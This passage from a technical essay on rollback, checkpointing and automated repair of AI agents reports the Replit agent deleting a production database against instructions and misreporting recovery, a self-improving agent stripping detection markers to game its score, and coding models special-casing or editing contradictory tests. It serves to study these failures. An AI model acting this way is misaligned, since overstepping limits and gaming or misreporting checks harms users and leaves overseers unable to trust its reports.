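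The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. If a network is down for ten minutes, three attempts within one minute will all fail even though the fault is transient. Spacing the attempts further apart makes them more informative. An agent can also turn a deterministic fault into an intermittent one, because it may include the missing field on one attempt and omit it on the next, so a retry can succeed without the fault being fixed.

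### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' apps. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his production database, even though he had told it to make no changes without permission. The database held the app's live data, including records on more than 1,200 executives.

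Lemkin says the agent then told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback could not restore a database, but the rollback worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and confirmed that the company had backups. He wrote that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation and that Replit would make it search the documentation in future. Replit also began separating development databases from production databases, so that an agent working on one could not delete the other.

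The agent's statement about rollback was generated text, and nobody had checked it against the list of backups. A repair program that relied on this statement would not have restored data that was recoverable. Repair programs should query the backup system directly and test the restored copy before replacing anything with it.

A checkpoint protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete it. Lemkin's data survived because the agent couldn't access the backups. If the shop keeps its backups on the same volume as its database, a command that deletes the volume deletes both. Backups on another machine are also at risk if the agent's login can delete them.

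### Paying twice

Suppose the shop's agent saves a checkpoint, refunds a customer $40 and crashes before it saves another. The system restores the checkpoint, in which the refund is still due. The agent pays again, so the customer receives $80 in total.

Payment services guard against duplicate payments with a reference number. If a second request has the same reference as the first, the service treats it as a repeat and doesn't pay again. But if the agent generates a new reference after the restore, the service processes the request as a new payment.

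In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoint restores using Claude Code's command-line program, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected payments with a repeated reference. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the duplicate payments to language models rarely writing exactly the same request twice, even at temperature 0. This explains some duplicates, but not necessarily these, because the references were random identifiers, which are supposed to differ every time. A conventional program that generated a new identifier after the restore would also have paid twice.

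The harness can prevent this failure by creating the reference before the checkpoint and attaching it to the request, so the model never writes it. It could also build the reference from the order number, but it would then need to add a counter to allow two legitimate refunds on one order.

A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In a second test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent had a one-time approval to delete a customer's data. After a restore, the agent held the approval again, and the service accepted it in both trials. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt to reuse one.

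These problems also occur outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or stale actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. Some reports involved no restore, such as one of a tool that ran twice after the user approved it once. The survey is therefore evidence that duplicated actions are common, but it doesn't measure how many come from rollback.

#### Why saving at a different moment isn't enough

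An agent that saves its progress before paying, to avoid paying twice, may not pay at all. If it marks a refund as paid, saves and then crashes before sending the money, the customer gets no refund, and the restored agent treats the refund as paid.

Wu and colleagues tested both orders, saving before the action and saving after it, on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They caused a failure between the action and the save, then resumed from the latest checkpoint.

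| Order | Workflows that repeated or skipped the action |
|---|---|
| Act, then save | 90 of 96 (93.8%) |
| Save, then act | 93 of 96 (96.9%) |

Every workflow failed at the worst possible moment, so these figures are a poor guide to how often duplicates occur in normal use. If the shop pays 10,000 refunds a month and the workflow crashes between the payment and the save for one in a thousand of them, about ten refunds a month could be paid twice.

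To avoid repeating or missing an action after a crash, the agent needs the outside service to support lookups or duplicate checks. Before paying, the harness can save a note that it is about to pay $40 under reference R17. After a crash at any point, it queries the bank for R17 and pays only if the reference doesn't exist. If a service offers neither a lookup nor a duplicate check, the harness can't tell whether retrying is safe, and a person may have to decide.

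Other systems keep a log of completed actions. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a system called Crab gives a restored agent the saved responses to actions it has already completed, so that it doesn't repeat them. Google says in its documentation that a plugin for ADK records model calls in a journal and recovers tool calls automatically.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would use a language model to compare each new request with the log. If the request means the same as a logged one, the agent would get the old response. If it differs in substance, for example because the recipient has changed, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they note that the comparing model could make mistakes. It might mistake a legitimate second refund of $40 for a repeat of the first.

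### When the fault is older than the checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint that already contains the fault brings the fault back, which is a particular risk with faults that take a long time to show. If the false note about delivery charges entered the agent's memory three weeks ago and the shop keeps daily copies for two weeks, every copy contains the note. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default, so an agent that changes files every few minutes can reach that limit in an afternoon.

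If a test can show whether the fault is present, the program can use binary search to find the last good checkpoint. It tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that can't contain the point where the fault first appears, and repeats. Twenty checkpoints take at most five tests. But if the fault is intermittent, each test needs several runs, because one clean run is weak evidence that a checkpoint is good.

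### When the world has moved on

A checkpoint that was correct when saved can be out of date by the time it is restored. The shop's agent may have checked that an item was in stock, or that an order was within the 30-day return period, and saved the conclusion. If the system restores that checkpoint two days later, the conclusion may no longer be true.

Vague wording makes this worse. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when they were read, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. After a restore, "refund at the current exchange rate" refers to a different rate. They recommend saving the actual time, version or value. The agent can then also tell that the information is old, though it still has to check what has changed.

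### When other people's work is in the way

A rollback can also remove changes unrelated to the fault. If the shop takes 40 orders an hour and restores its whole database to a copy from three hours ago, it loses 120 orders. Zheng and colleagues' survey includes a complaint that undoing one agent's work in Cursor, a code editor, also undid the work of other agents.

STRATUS reduces this damage by restoring only the resources it changed and by letting only one of its agents write at a time. However, this restriction may not stop a human engineer from editing the same settings. If an engineer corrects a service after STRATUS has changed it, restoring the old description would also remove the correction. Before restoring a resource, a program could check whether it has changed since the agent last edited it and, if so, ask a person how to proceed.

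### When the evidence disappears

The conversation, logs and half-finished files in the failed state are often the best evidence of what went wrong, and a rollback may overwrite all of them. In ADK, the model "effectively forgets" everything after the rewind point, so it may make the same mistake again.

Keeping the agent's history while restoring the files avoids this, and Cline offers that choice. But the history may contain statements that are no longer true, such as the note that the tests passed. It is better to save the failed state separately, restore everything to the same moment, and give the agent a short account of what it tried and why it failed. E2B makes saving the failed state easy, because it restores a snapshot in a new virtual computer and doesn't have to overwrite the old one. STRATUS undoes its changes to the cloud service but carries the agent's reflections on the failed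 attempt into the next one.

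## Rolling back self-modifications: the EvoUndo experiments

An agent that changes its own harness may later need to undo the change if, for example, a new tool causes a regression. Restoring an old copy of the whole harness would also discard every improvement made since then. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that every edit to a harness should come with a description of how to roll it back. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that end-to-end guarantees of this kind are not yet standard.

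### What an undo has to know

Suppose the shop's agent raises the timeout on its currency tool from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the configuration contains only the 60, so a program has to record the 30 before the change. The program also has to record whether the setting existed. If the tool had been using a built-in default, the correct undo is to delete the setting, because any value left there would override the default.

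An ordered chain is harder to restore. Many harnesses pass each request through a series of small programs called middleware, which might check the customer's identity, apply the refund policy and then write to a log. If the agent inserts a rate limiter at the front, the undo has to remove it and leave the others in their old order. An instruction to remove the first program will remove the wrong one if another has since been added ahead of the limiter. If the agent moved an existing limiter, the undo needs its old position. Putting the programs in the wrong order can matter as much as leaving one out, since the policy check may rely on the identity check having run.

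Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, tested whether language models can write undo procedures for changes to a harness. Each proposal in their system has four parts:

- The forward change, m, alters the harness.
- The witness program, w, runs before the change and records the old values, including whether each one existed.
- The recovery program, u, reverses the change.
- The effect contract, C, lists the parts of the harness that the change affects.

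If the harness starts in state s, recovery produces the state

ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), r)

where r is a receipt that the change produces as it runs. The receipt covers information that doesn't exist beforehand. For example, a new network connection gets its identifier only when it opens, and the recovery program needs that identifier to close it.

A model could make its undo look complete by leaving an effect out of the contract. To prevent this, EvoUndo compares the harness before and after the change and rejects the proposal if it finds an effect the contract doesn't list. In a separate test, this check caught all 300 incomplete contracts and raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones.

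### Testing the undo from many starting states

A recovery program can work in the state the model wrote it for and fail in others. For example, setting the timeout to 30 is right only if the old value was 30. Deleting a newly installed tool restores the old state only if no other tool had that name before. If the new tool replaced an older one, deleting it leaves the agent with neither.

EvoUndo therefore tests recovery from many starting states. The requirement is

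P(ŝ ≃ s and E(m, s) ⊆ C) ≥ 0.85, for s drawn from Q

Here Q is a distribution of starting states and E(m, s) is the set of effects the software observes. The symbol ≃ means the recovered state is equivalent to the original. Settings, tools, file contents and middleware order must match, but timestamps and temporary identifiers may differ.

In the main experiment, a recovery program first had to succeed in all ten development states, whose failures the model could learn from. It then had to succeed in at least 19 states in each of two sets of 20 hidden states. The first set varied familiar things, such as missing settings or tools that already existed. The second had a different structure, such as an occupied network port or an unfamiliar filter at the front of the chain. A program with an independent 85% chance of succeeding in each hidden state would pass both sets only about 3% of the time.

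The Self-Healing Harness replays old sessions to see whether a new rule breaks anything. EvoUndo tests whether a change can be removed cleanly, which may be impossible even if the change does no harm. The test checks only the final state. A recovery program that removed the identity check and restored it a moment later would pass, although requests could get through without being checked in between.

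### Which changes were hard to undo

Sah and colleagues had a model write one proposed change for each of 600 tasks, without examples or second attempts. EvoUndo admitted 281 of the changes. Another 122 did not improve the harness's capability, which here means they didn't meet the task's stated goal, such as having a working rate limiter in place. The remaining 197, or 41% of the 478 changes that met the goal, failed the recovery test.

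The table uses 100 tasks of each kind. An event listener is code that runs when something happens, such as a new order.

| Kind of change | Admitted | No improvement | Improved but failed recovery | Failures among improving changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Event listeners | 91 | 0 | 9 | 9% |
| Several kinds at once | 29 | 40 | 31 | 52% |
| Tools | 38 | 15 | 47 | 55% |
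| Files and connections | 26 | 39 | 35 | 57% |
| Middleware | 1 | 24 | 75 | 99% |

No plain configuration change failed, probably because a setting is stored in one place and has one old value. Of the 76 middleware changes that were improvements, 75 failed.

The 41% measures how often a model's first attempt at an undo went wrong, not the share of changes that were irreversible. Sah and colleagues also wrote a conventional program, with no language model, that records the old values and undoes the operations in reverse order, as STRATUS does. Given enough kinds of operation to work with, it produced a valid recovery for 191 of the 197 failures. It failed on the other six because of its own flaws, such as picking the wrong position in a middleware chain.

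### Why repair recovered none of the 197

When an undo failed, EvoUndo gave the model feedback and up to four attempts to rewrite the witness program, the recovery program and the contract. The repair experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

With feedback that named the type of defect, the repair loop fixed 114 of 120 changes with deliberately planted defects, while starting afresh without feedback fixed four. On the 197 natural failures, the same feedback led to no repairs, and neither did a generic error message, the verifier's raw output or specific advice. Starting afresh fixed six. Of the natural failures, 180 fitted none of the planted categories. Anyone who had tested the repair loop only on planted defects would have expected it to fix nearly everything.

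Sah and colleagues attribute the failures to two obstacles.

The first obstacle is the recovery language, the fixed list of operations that a recovery program may use. The basic language can restore settings, prompts, tools and routing (the rules that decide which model handles a request). It can't restore a listener, a file, a network connection or the order of a middleware chain. In the basic language, the conventional program could reverse only 48 of the 197 changes. Another 143, half of them middleware changes, needed a richer language that adds the missing operations and can combine them in a set order. Feedback can't help the model undo a change if the language can't express the undo. With detailed feedback, 48% of the model's responses on these 143 tasks contained an operation outside the basic language, and the software rejected them.

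Oddly, 91 of 100 listener changes still passed at the first attempt, perhaps because the restriction applied only to the later repairs.

The second obstacle is missing information about the state. The basic language was sufficient for 48 tasks, 45 of which were tool changes, but the ordinary feedback told the model only which subsystem was affected and that its recovery was incomplete. Exact feedback added the address of each remaining difference and the order of the original operations. The experiment crossed the two kinds of feedback with the two languages:

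| Feedback and language | Recovered, of 48 tasks that the basic language can express | Recovered, of 143 tasks that need the richer language |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse feedback, basic language | 0 | 0 |
| Exact feedback, basic language | 38 (79%) | 0 |
| Coarse feedback, richer language | 38 (79%) | 142 (99%) |
| Exact feedback, richer language | 34 (71%) | 133 (93%) |

The two zeros in the last column are true almost by definition, because those 143 tasks are the ones the conventional program could not reverse in the basic language. The 142 is more informative because it shows that, once the right operations were available, the model usually assembled them correctly with only coarse feedback.

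The first column of results suggests that the two obstacles are harder to separate than Sah and colleagues imply. Without exact feedback, the richer language rescued 38 of the 48 tasks, although none of them needed its extra operations. The software may have been rejecting attempts that used a forbidden operation unnecessarily, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because only 15% of responses on these tasks had that problem when the model had exact feedback in the basic language. It is also unclear which part of the exact feedback helped, since the model received all of it together and the verifier's raw output had helped with none of the 197.

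### When more feedback lowered success

With the richer language, the model made 133 recoveries with exact feedback and 142 with coarse feedback. Ten tasks succeeded only with coarse feedback and one only with exact feedback, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). Sah and colleagues found that in those ten tasks, the model given exact feedback had broken the recovery into the wrong pieces, put operations in the wrong order or overwritten too much. A list of separate differences may lead a model to patch each one instead of restoring the whole chain, but their analysis doesn't establish the cause.

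The drop did not recur when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3.8-27B on 96 of the tasks. Using the richer language, Qwen recovered 18 of 48 tasks with coarse feedback and 21 of 48 with exact feedback. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +17 percentage points, so exact feedback may have hurt slightly or helped considerably. The replication also forced the model's output into a fixed format, so the two experiments differ in more than the model.

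The two main effects recurred with Qwen. In the basic language, exact feedback raised its recoveries from 3 to 26 of 48. On tasks that needed the richer language, access to that language raised its recoveries from 0 to 18 of 48. On the same 48 tasks, gpt-oss-120b had recovered 47, so a sufficient language doesn't guarantee success with every model.

A repair program could start with coarse feedback and add detail only when that fails. Sah and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

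### Results on new tasks

The main experiment leaked information about the hidden states, because the feedback after each failed attempt included the overall scores on them. These scores showed whether the model was getting closer. Sah and colleagues removed them in a further test with 300 new tasks, 100 hidden states and the richer language. They also varied the number of development states.

| Development states | Passed them | Passed them but failed the hidden test | Passed both |
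|---|---|---|---|
| 2 varied | 179 | 30 (17%) | 149 |
| 10 varied | 134 | 8 (6%) | 126 |
| 20 varied | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| 10 similar | 173 | 20 (12%) | 153 |

Bad recovery programs passed tests on ten similar states about twice as often as tests on ten varied states, which supports testing an undo in states unlike the original.

Stricter testing also rejected good programs. A recovery program that works in 96% of states has a 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests. With 20 development states, EvoUndo rejected 47 programs that would have passed the hidden test. No bad program got through, but with only 105 programs, the true rate of bad programs getting through could be as high as about 3%.

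With ten varied development states, only 42% of the new tasks passed both tests, much lower than the 77% of changes (461 of 600) admitted after repair in the main experiment. For middleware, at least 72 of 100 changes were admitted by the end of the main experiment, but only 6 of 50 new tasks passed even the hidden test alone. The new tasks may have been harder, and the hidden test was different, but the 99% recovery rate probably overstates how well the method would handle unfamiliar changes.

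The order of difficulty also changed. Listener changes, which had mostly passed at the first attempt, never passed all 20 development states, though 32 of 50 passed the hidden test. Configuration changes were the easiest and middleware changes were among the hardest in both sets of tasks, but the order in between is uncertain.

### Copying the old values works better

On the same 300 tasks, Sah and colleagues compared EvoUndo with a much simpler method, which copies the parts of the harness that a change will touch and later restores them. In this comparison, a second, legitimate change followed the first, and each method had to undo the first while keeping the second.

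| Method | Second change in a different part | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the touched parts | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

EvoUndo did not succeed on any task where the simple copy failed. When a program can copy the old values exactly, asking a language model to write the undo adds cost and errors. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where a simple copy isn't enough, such as live connections, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage there.

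Both methods often failed when the second change affected the same part as the first. If the agent adds a rate limiter and then a spam filter to one chain, restoring the old chain removes both. The released EvoUndo package blocks an undo that conflicts with later changes. This keeps the spam filter, but the limiter also stays until someone resolves the conflict.

### What the modelled harness leaves out

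EvoUndo is a preprint by four independent researchers, and there is little outside evidence on it. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovery by agents that use tools, tests a scripted version of EvoUndo on two tasks and warns against treating the result as a general estimate of performance. Sah and colleagues' experiments use a model of a harness, with synthetic tasks and no customers or outside services.

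The EvoUndo experiments also held the forward change fixed while the model repaired its undo. This prevented the model from passing the test by weakening the change until there was nothing to reverse. But it also ruled out the sensible remedy of choosing a change that is easier to undo, as STRATUS does when it moves a file instead of deleting it. The experiments therefore did not test how often an agent could find an equally useful but more reversible change.

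The modelled harness has no long-term memory either. *ChronoMem* (2026) proposes version control for an agent's memory, so that the whole memory can be returned to an earlier version. But even an exact restore doesn't correct what the agent has already derived from a faulty entry or tool, such as a help page that repeats the false note about delivery charges. Chen, Feng and colleagues surveyed several hundred papers for *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) and found little evidence on how to repair these later effects of a bad update. EvoUndo's main test can't detect them, because it reverses each change before the agent has done any work with it.

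A self-edit can also break the code that would undo it. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system whose agent rewrites its own harness while it works. The system keeps a few things where the agent can't edit them, including a history that can only be added to, earlier versions of the agent's memory and files, and a "guardian" program that decides whether new harness code takes effect. It can restore the harness code, the agent's stored data and the working environment separately. Because the history survives each rollback, the agent can still see which edit failed.

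Keeping old versions avoids the need to write an undo for each change. By default, though, the guardian checks only that the new code builds, so an edit that builds and then refunds every delivery charge would take effect. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a stronger guardian could observe how the new code behaves over a longer period.

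## Repairs that pass the check and leave the fault

By default, Exo checks whether new code builds. That check is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what people want, which is a working agent. Tests, error logs and a language model's scores are also proxies. So is accuracy, which would have hidden the missed cases of brain fog. A repair system usually keeps the changes that improve its proxy, and some of those changes leave the fault in place.

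### GenProg: passing tests by deleting code

Automated program repair had this problem before language models could write useful code. GenProg, one of the best-known early systems, makes random edits to a faulty C program, keeps the versions that pass the most tests, and edits those again. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind this claim.

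| GenProg's patches | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported as successful | 414 |
| Gave the right output for every test input | 110 |
| Gave the right output, but amounted to a single deletion | 104 |
| Correct | 5 |

A "single deletion" here also includes adding one statement that exits a function or the program early, so the code after it never runs. The five correct patches repaired two of the 105 bugs.

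Most of the 414 patches failed because the tests checked too little. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally means success, and ignored the image it produced. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that gave wrong output. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP and the harness ran it on the copy that GenProg had just patched, so a patch could pass by breaking the test script.

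Most of the 110 patches that did give the right outputs were also wrong, but the tests covered too few cases to reveal it. In one libtiff bug, a security check rejected an input it should have allowed. GenProg's patches removed the check, which let that input through but also let attackers run their own code on the machine again. The patches passed because no test included an input the check should have rejected.

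Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, so passing these tests evidently required little understanding of the bug. Kali found correct patches for three bugs and GenProg for two.

GenProg didn't write better patches when it was given better tests. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. A good check can reject bad repairs, but it can't make a system able to write good ones. Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, but they can also find many more ways to pass a bad test.

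### Four ways to stop an exception

An exception is an error that stops a program unless other code catches it. A program swallows an exception when it catches the error and continues as if nothing had happened.

Suppose the shop's website starts sending currency codes in small letters. The currency tool has a rate for "EUR" but not for "eur", so a €40 return raises an exception and the support agent's run stops. At a rate of 1.10, the agent should have quoted $44. A repair program reruns this return and accepts any change that lets the run finish without an exception. All of these changes would pass:

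- **Capitals:** the tool converts the code to capitals before it looks up the rate. This removes the fault.
- **Extra row:** the tool gets a new entry for "eur" with a rate of 1.10. This is an overfitted repair, which works on the case that failed but not on similar ones.
- **Rate of 1:** the tool catches the exception and uses a rate of 1. This is a suppressed symptom.
- **Handover:** the tool catches the exception and passes the refund to a person, and the agent reports that the lookup is still broken. This is a disclosed workaround. The fault remains, but no customer gets a wrong quote and someone knows what needs fixing.

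| Change | The failed €40 return | A new return in pounds | Comparison with the bank's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | $44 | Correct quote | Agrees |
| Extra row | $44 | Exception | Agrees for euros until the rate moves |
| Rate of 1 | $40 | Wrong quote, no exception | Disagrees |
| Handover | No quote | No quote | No quote to compare |

Held-out cases, which the program didn't use when it wrote the repair, expose the extra row. If the check still looks only for exceptions, these cases won't reveal the rate of 1, because the tool now suppresses exceptions for every currency. Loosening AutoMOOSE's solver tolerance could hide a bad mesh in the same way, since new runs would finish too. Detecting a suppressed symptom requires an independent signal, one that the repair can't affect, such as the bank's own rates. An independent signal can also confirm a disclosed workaround, for example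 if the number of refunds waiting for a person matches the number of failed lookups.

Another test is to remove the repair and try to reproduce the original fault. If the €40 return works without the repair, something else ended the fault, perhaps the website's switch back to capitals. If the exception reappears, the repair was having an effect, but the test gives this result for both the conversion to capitals and the rate of 1. The test is more informative when a repair has several parts. Suppose an agent converts the code to capitals and also swallows exceptions. If the program stops swallowing exceptions but keeps the conversion, and the return still gets a quote of $44, the fault is gone. For a disclosed workaround, the same test shows when someone has fixed the lookup and the handover is no longer needed.

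None of these tests is foolproof. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, found incorrect solutions that passed the held-out tests as well as the visible ones. An agent that writes its own checks may also write bad ones. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four current coding agents wrote checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. Their checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%.

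### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for an LLM agent. Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. Each iteration goes as follows:

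1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive. An agent with a high score and few children is more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The DGM tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

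The model's weights stay the same throughout. After 80 iterations, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes the agents made to themselves included finer editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

These gains carried over to a second benchmark and a newer model, so they were not just overfitting. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

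#### The agent that removed the evidence

These agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool, when its context became very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM again to see whether it could repair this. The harness put special markers in the log at each real tool call, and a detector searched the model's own text for these markers, which would mean the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for avoiding false calls and, if it did, up to one more for using tools every time the harness called the model, so a perfect average was 2.0.

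One agent scored 2.0 after only two self-edits by rewriting its logging code so that the markers no longer appeared, despite instructions not to change them. The detector found no markers in the model's text and therefore counted no false calls, although the agent had not solved the problem.

The agent's score was perfect, so it gave no sign of the problem. The evidence was in the edit, which the DGM's archive had kept. Similarly, HarnessX's run records showed that a tool was exploiting the answer format. Jenny Zhang and colleagues don't report how many false calls the DGM agent still made.

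They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. But the code that wrote the markers belonged to the agent, so it could change the evidence without seeing the detector. The PHP tests had a similar weakness, because the program under repair also ran the test. Held-out tasks would not have exposed the cheating, since the edit removed the markers on every task. A record kept outside the agent's code would have been a better signal. For example, if the agent claims to have run six tests but the operating system recorded no test command, the claim is false.

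Another agent scored 1.67, and Jenny Zhang and colleagues found no cheating in it. However, one approach its ancestors explored was to delete a false tool call from the model's text after the harness found that the tool hadn't run. This stops the agent from relying on an invented result later, but the tests still haven't run. Unless the harness then runs them or tells the model that they are missing, the deletion is closer to suppressing the symptom than to repairing the fault.

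### How often agents satisfy a wrong test

The DGM example is a single case, but Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured in *ImpossibleBench* how often coding agents pass tests by violating the task's written specification. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and altered the tests to contradict the specification. For example, a task might require a function that recognises prime numbers while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. In some versions they changed one expected value, and in others they added a test that contradicts an existing one.

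A correct program fails these tests, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification or editing the tests. Under the instructions, the agent must not edit the tests and must stop and explain if it finds a flawed one, so the ideal pass rate is 0%.

Two papers give rates for newer models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench version, and *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) built conflicting SWE-bench tasks in the same style.

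| Model | Tasks | Passed by violating the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one value changed | 76% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 54% |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one value changed | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench, tests in conflict with the description | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one value changed | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one value changed | 5.6% |
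| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one value changed | 3.3% |

The table shows that the behaviour persists in current models and that its rate varies greatly with the model and the kind of task. It can't show whether models are getting better or worse, because the papers used different prompts and tools.

All the Claude 5.5 violations were special cases, such as a line that returns the wrong answer for exactly the input in the altered test. None of these models passed a task with contradictory tests, which a single special case can't satisfy. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 had got around a test that required one value to equal two different strings by writing a new type of object that counts as equal to any string.

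A repair that passes the tests can also make a program less secure. In an example from Biyani and Dvijotham, the agent was told to preserve a defence that gives a user a new session identifier so that an attacker can't reuse an old one. An altered test conflicted with this, so the agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed. GenProg had removed libtiff's security check for much the same reason.

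Some of the measured violations may be less serious than they sound. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks with a changed value, and 66 of 348 with contradictory tests, because the altered test files were broken, and some did not compile. *EvilGenie* also notes that many of the reported violations are corrections to a wrong test. A colleague who corrected the test about the number 7 and told the team would be helping them. Here the agent had instructions not to edit tests, but its edit is closer to a workaround than to a special case hidden in the code.

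### What lowers the rate, and what it costs

Zhong and colleagues tried several changes to the agent's instructions and surroundings.

| Change | Effect on violations | Cost on the original, sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks | No significant loss |
| Hidden tests | Near zero on SWE-bench | Lower scores |
| Read-only tests | No more edited tests, but special cases remain | Largely avoids the loss from hiding the tests |
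| Option to stop and ask for a person | On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12% | Small loss |
| One submission instead of several | Average fell from 38% to 33% on contradictory SWE-bench tasks | Pass rate fell from 83% to 80% |

The strict prompt worked less well on larger tasks. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 still committed violations on 54% of the contradictory tasks with it, compared with 66% under a looser prompt. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. The last row matters for repair systems that retry, because the agent learns more from each failed attempt about what the test will accept.

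On 60 LiveCodeBench tasks with one value changed, Ghosh counted 22 violations by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the ordinary prompt. Adding one sentence to the prompt reduced the count to eight when the sentence announced an AI reviewer, six when it announced a human reviewer, six when it said only that the session was recorded, and one when it told the model not to special-case tests. On 30 sound tasks, the model passed 28 or 29 with each added sentence and 29 without one, though a sample this small could miss a modest loss. Ghosh notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of being reminded of a rule from that of expecting to be caught.

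A language model can also review the finished work, but its verdict is another proxy for correctness. Zhong and colleagues' reviewing models detected 86–89% of violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one SWE-bench task, an agent had to replace outdated setting names, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. The agent followed the test and called this "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

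#### Checking the test before the repair

Biyani and Dvijotham try to find the conflict before the agent starts. In their system, SpecGuard, one agent translates the task description, without seeing the tests, into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and another translates the tests. Lean then checks whether the specification fails any of them.

With GPT-5.6 Sol doing the translation, SpecGuard flagged 57% of conflicting tasks, cleared 8% and was inconclusive on the rest, at an average cost of $0.26 per task. It also flagged 6% of sound tasks. If one task in 20 had a conflict, about two in three flags would be false alarms. Holding back the inconclusive tasks as well would catch about 92% of conflicts but delay roughly 24% of sound tasks.

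A simpler method, a majority vote of five model judgements, flagged slightly more conflicts (60%) and only 2.3% of sound tasks. However, it cleared the other 40% of conflicting tasks as sound, and it cost $0.84 per task. SpecGuard gives false reassurance less often, and for 51% of the conflicting tasks it produces a proof that others can check. The proof is reliable only if the task was translated faithfully, and a manual audit found that this was true of 52 out of 60 certificates.

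### When the agent says what it did

After the Claude 5.5 models had passed an impossible task, Ghosh also asked them for a final report on what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 reports, the model named its special case. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no visible text.

A special case is still a bad repair when the agent discloses it, because the function gives a wrong answer, but disclosure lets someone reject it. A repair loop that accepts a change as soon as the tests pass will accept the special case before anyone asks about it. It will also discard the work of an agent that writes a correct function, leaves the faulty test failing and explains why. To avoid both errors, the harness can request the agent's report before it accepts a change, and hold back any change for which the agent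 reports making an exception for the test.

This works only if the agent recognises what it has done. The special cases in Ghosh's experiment were easy to recognise because the model had written a line of code for one specific input. An agent that considers an exchange rate of 1 a sensible default for a missing currency may sincerely report that it has fixed the currency tool.
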